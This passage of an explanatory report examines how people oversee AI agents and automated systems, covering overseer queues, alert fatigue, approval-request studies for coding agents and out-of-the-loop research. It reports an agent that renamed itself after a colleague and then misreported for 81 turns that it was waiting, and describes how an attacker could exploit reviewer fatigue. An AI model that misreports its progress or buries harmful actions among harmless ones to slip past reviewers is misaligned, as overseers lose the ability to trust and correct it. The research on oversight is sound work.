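During the surge, the queue grows by 60 − 30 = 30 requests a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and the last one in line will wait 600 ÷ 30 = 20 minutes. When arrivals return to 20 a minute, the overseers reduce the backlog by only 30 − 20 = 10 requests a minute, so they need an hour to clear it.

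If harm becomes irreversible after ten minutes, half of the 1,200 requests that arrive during the surge get their answer too late, and so do another 600 that arrive in the half hour afterwards, when the original problem is over. During that half hour, an overseer watching only the arrival rate would think the crisis had ended.

The length of the recovery depends on how busy the overseers normally are. If 28 requests arrived in an ordinary minute instead of 20, overseers could clear only two a minute from the backlog, and the same 600 requests would take five hours. Keeping overseers almost fully occupied saves a company money on ordinary days but makes its recovery from a surge very slow. Recovery could also take longer than calculated here, because the calculation leaves out any new requests caused by the waiting ones. In San Francisco, stalled cars blocked other cars, which could then need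 help too.

### Shared causes and fan-out

Staffing for average demand works if agents run into trouble independently. Suppose the 30 overseers are responsible for 1,800 agents, each of which asks for help about once every 90 minutes. That produces the normal 20 requests a minute, or 400 in 20 minutes. If the requests are independent, that total will typically vary by only about 20 either way, so it will almost never exceed the 600 that the overseers can clear. But if a single cause makes two-thirds of the agents ask within the same 20 minutes, the overseers will receive 1,200 requests, as in the surge above.

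When agents call for help independently, the total number of calls varies less relative to its average as the fleet grows, so a large fleet can seem to need relatively few overseers. But adding agents doesn't smooth out calls that share a cause, which increase in proportion to the size of the fleet.

Researchers who study people supervising several robots use a measure called fan-out, which estimates how many robots one person can manage. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and on interaction time, which is how long a person needs to deal with it:

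Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

If an agent works for 89 minutes and then needs one minute of help, fan-out is 90, so the 60 agents assigned to each overseer in the example seem manageable. In the surge, the agents ask on average once every 30 minutes, so fan-out falls to 30 and each overseer has twice as many agents as one person can manage. Later versions of the measure also count the time a robot spends waiting for a busy person, which lowers the figure further. Fan-out therefore has to be calculated for the worst conditions that the agents are likely to share, because a figure from a normal day will be too high during a surge.

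Outsiders cannot calculate the workload of remote staff for driverless taxis. Waymo reports in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one person for about 43 cars, although at the March hearing the company declined to give the ratio of remote staff to its operating fleet. Calculating the workload would also require knowing how often the cars ask for help. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, for that figure, and all seven refused to give it.

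Besides the San Francisco blackout, there was another mass stoppage on 31 March 2026, when more than a hundred of Baidu's driverless taxis froze at the same time in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Some passengers were trapped for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). According to The Republic, one passenger's screen displayed a message saying that the driving system had malfunctioned and staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. A company that can reach one broken-down car within five minutes may be unable to do so when a hundred stop at once.

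AI agents that run on the same model or depend on the same online service can fail for the same reason. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs, the model provider's content filter had cut off the coordinating agent. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The runs were benchmark tests and did not happen at the same time. They still show that a shared fault can also produce wrong results without any calls for help, so an empty queue is weak evidence that the agents are working properly.

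Much smaller groups can also overload a person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives the example of two agents that have paused for an answer from the same person. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and the other whether a customer can combine two discounts. Whether either should have asked depends on how busy the person is and what the other agent needs, and neither agent can judge that from its own task. The paper also finds that an agent may ask sooner when it has more work it can do without an answer, because waiting delays less of its work. Asking sooner can then add to the demand on the person.

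Some companies let staff adjust the threshold for escalation. The paper cites customer-service agents at the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, whose escalation rules can change when few people are available. Raising the threshold shortens the queue, but it also leaves agents to handle more uncertain cases without human help. When one fault affects many agents, those cases are more likely than usual to involve a real problem.

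## Why do people stop reading alerts and approval requests?

An alert is useful only if the overseer reads it, however quickly it arrives. People stop reading alerts when nearly all of them are false. They also stop when alerts arrive faster than anyone can read them, even if every one is true.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents have 100,000 interactions a day, 10 of which are dangerous. A detector catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Because 99,990 of the interactions are harmless, even this low error rate produces about 1,000 false alerts, compared with about 10 true ones, so only about one alert in 100 is true.

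The share of alerts that are true therefore depends on how common danger is (the base rate) as well as on the detector. Catching every dangerous interaction would add only one true alert every ten days. Flagging a smaller share of harmless interactions helps far more. If the detector flagged 0.1% of them, there would be about 100 false alerts a day and one alert in 11 would be true. At 0.01%, about half would be true. But safer agents make each alert less likely to be true. If only one interaction a day were dangerous, the original detector would raise about 1,000 false alerts for each true one.

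An overseer who carefully checks 50 of the original alerts has a 61% chance of finding nothing wrong in any of them. Each check takes time from other work, so skipping the next one seems reasonable, though it may be bad for the company. If a check costs $5, checking all 1,010 alerts costs about $5,000 a day, which is worth paying if each dangerous interaction would cost more than about $500. But the overseer spends time on checks all day and rarely sees the benefit.

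### How people respond to unreliable alarms

People respond less to alarms after many false ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% responded to all or none.

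Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 10% of alarms are true, a person who ignores them all is right 90% of the time. A person who answers a random 10% is right only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), because most of the alarms they answer are false and most of the true ones go unanswered.

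Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found more people who gave up on alarms altogether. In their first experiment, 56 students did mental arithmetic while running quality control in a simulated chemical plant. An alarm flagged containers that might be faulty, and the students decided whether to send each one back. By the second half of the experiment, students responded to about 16% of alarms if only 10% of their alarms were true, and to almost all of them if at least 70% were true.

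The averages combine very different habits. Among the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. Ignoring most alarms left more time for arithmetic, and students in these groups did somewhat better at it.

The scoring made ignoring alarms more attractive than it should be in a real plant. Participants lost two points for missing a fault, the same as for intervening unnecessarily, whereas an overseer of agents may have to weigh a minute of checking against the loss of a database. The study also used students in short sessions, and even the least reliable alarms were true about ten times as often as those in the example above.

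A later experiment in the same series suggests that it helps to let people check alarms against other data. The cry-wolf effect shrank greatly when participants could do this, even when checking took more effort, although the workload from other tasks did affect how people responded. In the motor order, the purchasing manager could have seen the error within seconds if an alert had shown the firm's total of 550 motors beside the supplier's 1,450. A message reporting only "unusual activity" would have required an investigation.

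False alarms do not always reduce responses. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* cites driving-simulator studies in which people complied with collision warnings at similar rates even though false-alarm rates differed. Its own participants ignored both reliable and unreliable warnings. A warning's reliability may matter less to drivers because they can usually check the road themselves. An overseer who sees agents only through alerts cannot independently check what the agents are doing.

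### Alarm floods

Most alarms in an alarm flood may be true, because one fault changes many measurements and each one that crosses its limit sets off its own alarm. A more accurate detector would not help, because the operator's problem is finding the fault that caused the alarms.

In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, lost cooling water and suffered severe damage. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that more than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and that the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The engineering firm Burns and Roe had recognised the danger of too many alarms when it designed the plant, but never resolved it. The panel also lacked an indicator the operators badly needed, one showing that the coolant was turning to steam. They had to work this out from separate pressure and temperature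 readings.

The crisis at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales developed more slowly. On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the plant. About five hours later, roughly 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Pumps had been filling a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, while the control system showed the valve as open. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

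*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, lists the excessive number of alarms among the failures because it made the operators respond less effectively. The alarms were only part of the cause, since the control screens also gave no overview of the process and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. But they had five hours, which would normally be ample time to act, and the flood of alarms made the last minutes almost useless.

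The process industries responded with limits on how many alarms one operator should receive. EEMUA 191, a British guide first published in 1999, recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, and no more than ten in the first ten minutes after a major disturbance. The American standard ISA-18.2, published in 2009, treats more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood. It also reserves the word "alarm" for a condition that requires a timely response, so a message that requires no action from the operator should not be an alarm.

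At Milford Haven, each operator's share was about 125 alarms in ten minutes, more than 12 times the limit set later. The 1,010 daily alerts in the agent example average seven every ten minutes around the clock. By the EEMUA standard, that is enough work for seven overseers at a time, even on an ordinary day when many agents aren't failing at once.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London was able to dismiss 711 warnings at once. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority and Financial Conduct Authority fined the bank a total of about £62 million over the incident and the weak controls behind it. The two regulators' *Final Notice* documents (both 2024) describe in detail which safeguards worked.

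The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The trader then checked the order's size in a field that normally showed the number of units multiplied by their price. The price feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58 million. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

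At 08:56, a pop-up listed the 711 warnings, with only the first 18 lines visible. Reading the rest meant scrolling through almost 40 screens, which the system did not require. Sixty-five warnings were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The other 646 were soft blocks, which a trader can override, and the trader overrode all of them. One soft block, at the bottom of the list, came from a $100 million limit on the whole basket. Because of the missing price data, it showed only that the system could not calculate the total, so even a trader who read every line would not have found the $444 billion figure.

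The table separates the safeguards that depended on someone reading a warning from those that acted automatically.

| Time | Safeguard | Depended on a reader? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:56 | Pop-up with 711 warnings | Yes | The trader overrode the soft blocks |
| 08:56 | Hard blocks in the order system | No | They stopped $248 billion |
| 08:56 | Second pop-up, showing a total of about $196 billion | Yes | The trader clicked "OK" |
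| 08:56 | Further blocks in the trading system | No | They stopped about $7 billion |
| 08:56 | 284 alerts about orders above $25 million each | Yes | The person on duty did not escalate them |
| 08:56–09:10 | Automatic suspensions | No | They halted orders worth $163 billion |
| 09:31 | E-mail from a second monitoring team | Yes | It arrived 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled |

None of the warnings that someone had to read stopped any of the order. The automatic safeguards blocked about $418 billion but let some $26 billion through. The trading program was spreading its sales over the whole day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30, about 15 minutes after entering it. Meanwhile, a leading index of European shares had fallen just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

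The second pop-up showed the total as a single figure, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended, so too many warnings cannot be the whole explanation. The first orders reached the trading system at 08:56:40, so the trader had dealt with both pop-ups in less than a minute. The Prudential Regulation Authority notes that traders could easily click through them. A trader who has just seen an apparently correct total and dismissed one routine pop-up may not read the next.

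The monitoring teams did no better. The 284 alerts appeared within six seconds on the screen of someone who had taken over another desk's monitoring eight minutes earlier because of scheduled leave. While the orders were trading, that person's own desk was asking colleagues and reading newswires to find out why share prices were falling. The second monitoring team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The trader discovered the error by chance at 09:07, while checking a junior colleague's work in a risk report. The report showed a large and growing bet against European shares instead of a bet of over $1 billion that they would rise.

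The hard blocks worked, but they covered only the quantities someone had chosen to limit. The limit for a single company's shares was $2 billion, which Citigroup later cut to $250 million. The London desk had no hard limit on the value of a whole basket, although the New York desk had had one since 2013. Such a limit would have stopped the entire order even if nobody had read the alerts.

### Approval requests from AI agents

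AI agents show people similar pop-ups many times a day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. Other leading developers do not appear to have published comparable numbers.

A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading. If 97% of an agent's commands are safe, a careful reviewer will approve about that many. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, so they do not approve everything automatically. A plan is a single decision that users can compare with what they want, whereas a command is often a technical step in the middle of the job. Plans may also need changing more often.

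Many users have switched the requests off. In June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed.

Anthropic also tested attention more directly. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent, and in each session replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An AI classifier that reviews commands in place of the user blocked 89% of the same commands.

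The decline from 17% to 5% fits alert fatigue, but more than four in five testers missed the danger even early on. They may have already had a habit of approving requests, or failed to recognise the commands as dangerous. The testers were working in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, so people may be more careful on real projects. Anthropic published the results to support its decision to make the classifier the default, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

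Reviewing an agent's finished work can become just as routine. In TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, Tony Garcia, who runs security at the financial technology company Infineo, describes an internal system that can produce dozens of AI-written code changes a day. He suggests that perhaps 99% of what reviewers see is fine, and that they will eventually approve the one change they should have questioned. This is his impression rather than a measurement, but he describes the same base-rate problem.

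### When more requests make a system less safe

If each request uses up some of a reviewer's attention, sending more actions for review could let more dangerous ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this effect. An AI model gives each of 125 coding-agent actions a risk score, and every action above a chosen score goes to a reviewer. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C reviews, after which reliability falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%:

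Reliability at review number n = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

With C set at 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, half at the 50th and a fifth from the 65th onwards. Escalating too few actions lets dangerous ones run without review, but escalating too many tires the reviewer with harmless requests before some of the dangerous ones arrive, so the safest setting is in between.

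| Reviews before fatigue begins (C) | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve without testing any people, and the result that safety peaks below full escalation follows from that assumption. All the figures also depend on one set of 125 actions, chosen to be difficult and labelled by one person. The 64% to 72% range therefore doesn't show how much a real company should escalate. Turan also assumed a reviewer who starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers began at 17%, below the level the model's reviewer falls to when exhausted.

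The same model illustrates how an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. A cautious system that sends 88% of routine actions for review would forward about 44 of the first 50, giving the malicious action a 40% chance of approval when C is 25. A system that forwards only 26% keeps the reviewer fresh until the attacker has added about 100 harmless actions, after which its protection also weakens.

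### Fewer alerts without more misses

Sending fewer alerts risks leaving out some that matter. Citigroup's second monitoring team missed most of the erroneous order's value because its system removed nearly all the alerts about suspended orders.

Anthropic measured this trade-off in its two-stage classifier. The first stage is quick and flags actions readily. On its own, it wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The second stage re-examines whatever the first flagged. With both stages, wrong flags fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. The figure for misses is imprecise because it comes from only 52 dangerous actions.

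If these rates applied to the 100,000 interactions with 10 dangerous ones, the first stage alone would raise about 8,500 false alerts a day and catch 9.3 of the dangerous interactions. Both stages together would raise about 400 false alerts and catch 8.3, so the second stage would filter out one dangerous interaction a day. An overseer who recognises 80% of the true alerts from the first stage alone would need to recognise about 90% of those from both stages to catch as many dangerous interactions. That seems achievable with 8,100 fewer false alerts to read, though the experiments with students and testers suggest that neither percentage should be assumed.

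Companies can also improve the trade-off without discarding alerts, for example by ranking them. An overseer who has time for 100 of the 1,010 alerts will find about one true alert by reading them in order of arrival. If a ranking by likely harm puts eight of the ten true alerts in the first 100, the overseer will find eight with the same work. The lack of such a ranking hurt Citigroup in May 2018, when its monitoring software listed alerts without regard to size. Staff resubmitted part of a large purchase that an exchange had rejected, but saw the alert about the matching sale only after the closing auction. Because the purchase went through without the sale, it pushed up the price and cost the bank $2.7 million.

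That software also failed to show that the purchase and the sale belonged together. Grouping related alerts can reveal a problem that looks minor in each one. The 284 alerts in 2022 were all for orders above $25 million from one trader, so a single alert could have shown that the trader had just sent orders worth at least $7.1 billion. Grouping is especially useful in an interaction crisis, where each agent's action may look ordinary. Claude Code uses a simple version. After its classifier blocks an agent three times in a row or 20 times in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user, who sees a pattern of blocked actions instead of one more command to approve.

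Both methods still depend on someone reading the alerts. A ranking can put the wrong alerts first, and an overseer who dismisses a grouped alert dismisses everything in it, much as Citigroup's trader did with the $196 billion total. Alerts can also go unread, as 97 automated e-mails about a fault did at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. A hard limit is more dependable for actions that no one should ever approve in a hurry. A company can set it high enough not to interrupt ordinary work and require a second person to lift it. Citigroup's existing $100 million warning on whole baskets would have needed working price data to serve as such a limit, because a block that lets orders through when it cannot calculate their value would also have failed that morning.

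## Why do people lose track of a process they only monitor?

An overseer who reads an alert may still not know what it refers to. In the motor case, the purchasing manager needed 15 minutes to work out what the agents had done, even though the records weren't technically difficult. A manager who had placed the orders personally would have known the usual total and noticed at once that the supplier was confirming far too many motors. This missing knowledge is a large part of the out-of-the-loop problem.

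People who only monitor a process can lose what psychologists call situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) links this loss to passive monitoring, and also describes declining vigilance, too much trust in the automation and the decay of manual skill. These causes call for different remedies. An alarm can make up for wandering attention, for example, but it can't restore a lost skill.

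### Bainbridge's argument

Much of the later research builds on Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge argues that designers who see people as unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator also has to watch the automation and take over when it fails. People are therefore left with the hard cases, and automation removes the routine work that would have given them practice.

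Bainbridge describes how people who used to run an industrial process by hand lose their skill through disuse when they only monitor it. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. After a long time monitoring, an expert may control the plant like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. An operator out of practice then has trouble telling whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own last adjustment.

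Operators also need time to learn the plant's current state. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone called to an automated plant in an emergency has to act without that preparation, which in the motor case would have taken most or all of the 18 minutes available.

A person also cannot check each decision as it happens if the computer decides faster than they can and takes more factors into account. They can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. And if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the person's judgement should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge calls this monitoring "an impossible task". She suggests that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, it should use methods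 and a pace they can follow, even if this is less efficient. For AI agents, this would mean running much more slowly.

She concludes that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. Her paper is an argument illustrated with examples from factories and cockpits, and not all of it applies to AI agents. An overseer who only has to press a pause button doesn't need manual skill. But the points about knowledge apply fully, because the overseer has to understand what the agents are doing to decide whether to press the button.

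### Attention and trust

Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Bainbridge takes this limit from laboratory vigilance studies published in 1950, and infers that people cannot reliably monitor for rare faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it. Someone then needs to notice if the alarm stops working. Kaber and Endsley give the example of a Northwest Airlines jet that crashed on take-off from Detroit in 1987, killing all but one of the people on board. The crew had not set the wing flaps correctly, and the system that should have warned them had failed.

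A traditional way to keep operators attentive is to have them write down readings at regular intervals, but Bainbridge points out that people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Reading an agent's progress reports could become just as mechanical. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of the 201 events in the log, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent, and an overseer who missed them would have seen only an agent waiting for a reply.

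Trust is a separate cause, because even a wide-awake person may decide that the automation does not need checking. This effect, called complacency, develops when automation is usually right, unlike alert fatigue, which comes from frequent false warnings.

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published two experiments on how well people monitor automation, with 40 people who used a simple flight simulator in four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched for malfunctions. The system caught a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, while for others the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were much worse at spotting the malfunctions it missed than people whose system varied. But when monitoring was their only task, people spotted these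 malfunctions well under both conditions.

The second result suggests that participants were able to monitor the automation but gave their attention to other work when it seemed predictable. An overseer who watches agents on top of a full-time job is in a similar position. The problem may be worse in practice than in experiments. People often miss an automated system's first failure and then do better on later ones because they have learned to expect them. Most experiments include several failures per session, while an overseer may have watched an agent for months without seeing it fail.

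### Watching instead of doing

People can pay attention to a process and still understand it less well than if they were running it. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) tested this with a navigation task and a computer adviser that later failed. Control ranged from fully manual to fully automatic, with intermediate levels where the computer recommended a choice, asked for consent before acting, or acted unless the person vetoed it. People with lower situation awareness took longer to decide what to do after the failure. Awareness depended strongly on how much control people had kept, and medium levels of automation preserved awareness better than full automation.

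Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations, including poorer vigilance, complacency and changes in the feedback people received. They concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing of information. People who choose a route have to compare the alternatives and afterwards know why they rejected some of them, while people who watch a computer choose can skip that comparison. The same probably applies to an overseer who approves an agent's plan without considering any other.

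Automation can also hide a developing fault from the person monitoring it. Bainbridge warned that automatic control may correct for a fault's effects until it no longer can. Kaber and Endsley describe a case of this on a Boeing 747 over the Pacific in the 1980s. One engine gradually lost power, and the autopilot compensated so well that the pilots did not realise how serious the problem was. When the autopilot reached its limit, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered control. An AI agent that keeps retrying a failing task or working around an error could hide a fault in the same way.

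It also matters which part of the work people hand over. In an experiment by Kaber and Endsley, 30 students eliminated coloured boxes moving towards the centre of a screen, with the work divided between student and computer in ten ways. In some trials the automation failed three times, for a minute each time. In others, the experimenters froze the screen at random moments and asked students what was going on, a standard way to measure situation awareness. Students eliminated the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer only helped carry it out, and fewer when the computer also helped devise the strategy.

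Passive monitoring did not always reduce awareness, though. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), another report by Endsley and Kaber on this kind of task, found that awareness tended to rise with the amount of automation, while performance after a failure hardly changed. Automation leaves people more time to look around, which may help them, but this advantage tends to disappear in studies that add a competing task.

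### Does more automation make failures worse?

Individual experiments conflict, so researchers have tried to combine their results. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) summarise a 2014 meta-analysis in which three of them combined 18 experiments. It tested what they call the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The hypothesis is that more automation improves performance while everything works, but worsens it when the automation fails.

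The meta-analysis used Kendall's tau, which shows how consistently one ranking follows another. An experiment with three degrees of automation has three pairs to compare. If performance improves with more automation in two pairs and declines in one, tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33. Tau is +1 if the measure always rises with automation and −1 if it always falls.

| Measure | Experiments with data | Average tau |
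|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The averages support the direction of the lumberjack effect but don't show its size. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the analysis recorded only whether each difference was statistically significant. Four of the 11 experiments on awareness found no relationship with automation, and two found that awareness increased with it. Most of the participants were students.

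The pattern was much stronger in six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects or carries out actions. Tau was +0.68 for performance while the automation worked and −0.90 for performance after it failed, though only some of the six measured performance after failure. AI agents fall in the riskier category because they choose actions and carry them out. The meta-analysis also gives little support to the idea that a medium degree of automation avoids the problem. Each increase in automation seemed to add some risk, though keeping people involved in choosing actions may keep that risk fairly low.

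In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same effect in licensed crews from nuclear power plants. The crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale control-room simulator while a computer system took over varying amounts of the work. Awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning also found none of the expected effects on workload or on how well the crews handled failures.

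Wickens and colleagues reply that the study was not a proper test. The failure was in a plant valve, and the system that guided crews through their procedures worked throughout. Good guidance might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve without making them better prepared for bad guidance. The study measured awareness by asking crews which readings were important, but an operator in trouble needs to know what the readings currently are. It did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the two sides of the trade-off. It also had only eight crews. They reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, even though their measured performance did not decline.

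Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They suspect the effect is trivially small outside the laboratory and see no reason to dismiss a study for finding no effect. Elsewhere, they explain that their approach grew out of twenty years of realistic simulator studies, and question how well simple models predict performance in complex work.

*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), also by Skraaning and Jamieson, uses three aviation incidents to make a good case against defining failure too narrowly. In the motor order, both agents kept running, and the harm came from their different readings of one number. A theory that covered only automation breakdowns would leave out many interaction crises.

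However, eight crews are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Every scenario also involved a valve that stayed open, so the crews were probably expecting trouble after the first scenario. The study is evidence that trained professionals can stay aware of a highly automated process, but weaker evidence that they generally do. Nuclear operators hold licences, work in teams and prepare for emergencies. A purchasing manager who oversees agents between other tasks is probably more like the students in the laboratory than like these operators, apart from knowing the business better than the students did.

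Clearer displays might help people keep track, but perhaps less with agents than with simpler machines. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found that operators benefited from seeing what the automation was doing when it controlled individual plant components. A further experiment did not find the same benefits when the automation carried out whole procedures, which is closer to what an AI agent does.

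### Is "complacency" an explanation?

Dekker and Hollnagel argued in 2004 that terms such as "complacency" rename a failure without explaining it. An investigator might say that an operator missed a fault because of complacency, then cite the missed fault as proof of complacency, so no evidence could show the explanation to be wrong.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the concepts in 2008, arguing that researchers can measure them separately from the failures they are supposed to explain. The two sides still disagree. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) considers the criticism "thoroughly debunked" by that reply. It also rejects a more recent claim that measures of situation awareness correlate poorly with performance. In *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024), Hollnagel and Dekker use Bainbridge's idea of a solution that makes a problem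 worse to criticize their own field's reliance on training, procedures, design and automation.

The objection is strongest against accident reports, where the accident is often the only sign of complacency. It is weaker against experiments that vary a suspected cause or measure awareness independently. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh varied how steady the automation's reliability was and counted missed malfunctions, so their conclusion did not depend on calling anyone complacent. Identifying specific conditions is also more useful to a company after an incident, because a finding that the overseer was complacent gives it nothing to change. A finding that the overseer had two other jobs and the agent had not failed in six months suggests several changes.

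### What happens to people who oversee AI agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and puts much of the blame on how companies design them. The design gives overseers a competing task, since users typically want to get their own work done while also judging whether each of the agent's actions is safe. The agent produces plans, reasoning, tool calls and results faster than anyone can study them. Interfaces present this material in the order the agent generates it, which may not be the easiest order for a person to understand.

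Overseers respond by taking shortcuts. According to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced software developers trust an agent's plan to predict what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These assumptions save time and are often right, but a plan does not show mistakes made in carrying it out, and tests find only the kinds of error that someone thought to test for. The same research found that developers became distant from the code they had to review and struggled to fix even simple problems in it. Experts also relied too much on agents when the work was slightly outside their expertise, as with an unfamiliar programming language.

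People who learn a job with an agent's help may never acquire the skills to oversee it. Bainbridge had a similar concern in 1983, when the first generation of automated plants was monitored by former manual operators, whose skills their successors would have no chance to develop. Companies that now assign experienced staff to oversee agents may likewise find that oversight works well for some years and then deteriorates as those people leave.

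Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor oversight could affect the agents themselves. Developers often train models on human feedback, which can include the choices users make while overseeing an agent. If users approve actions without examining them, later models may learn to repeat any mistakes those users missed.

This position paper takes some of its evidence from other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot. It makes a plausible case that overseeing agents erodes people's ability to oversee them, but does not measure how quickly or how far. However, Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding agent interrupt it more often than beginners do, which suggests that practice at supervising can build some skills while others fade.

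A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues measured skill loss more directly, at four colonoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. It compared examinations that doctors performed without the AI before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. All of the doctors were highly experienced.

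The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the decline. Still, it measured how well experts perform without the automation, which was Bainbridge's concern. Even though the doctors still operated the instrument and made the decisions themselves when they used the AI, their unaided results were worse within months. A hospital that checked only its AI-assisted examinations would not have seen the change.

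## Why does automation surprise the people who supervise it?

An overseer can be alert, practised and looking at the right screen, and still not know why the automation did what it did. *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) describes such surprises among airline crews, including cases where the automation fails to do something the crew expected. One cause is a mode error, in which a person gives a command that would be right in one mode but has a different effect in the current one. For example, a driver might press the accelerator without noticing that the car is in reverse. Modes can also change without a direct command, when software responds to a sensor reading or an earlier input.

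Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, draw on surveys, incident reports and simulator studies of airline crews. They find that the risk of surprise is greatest when three conditions coincide: the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, its users have gaps in their understanding of how it behaves in different situations, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Software on the Boeing 737 MAX later met the first condition when it pushed the nose down.

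Training accounts for some of the gaps in pilots' knowledge. Instructors told Woods and Sarter that they taught some basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest on the job. Pilots described incidents with questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

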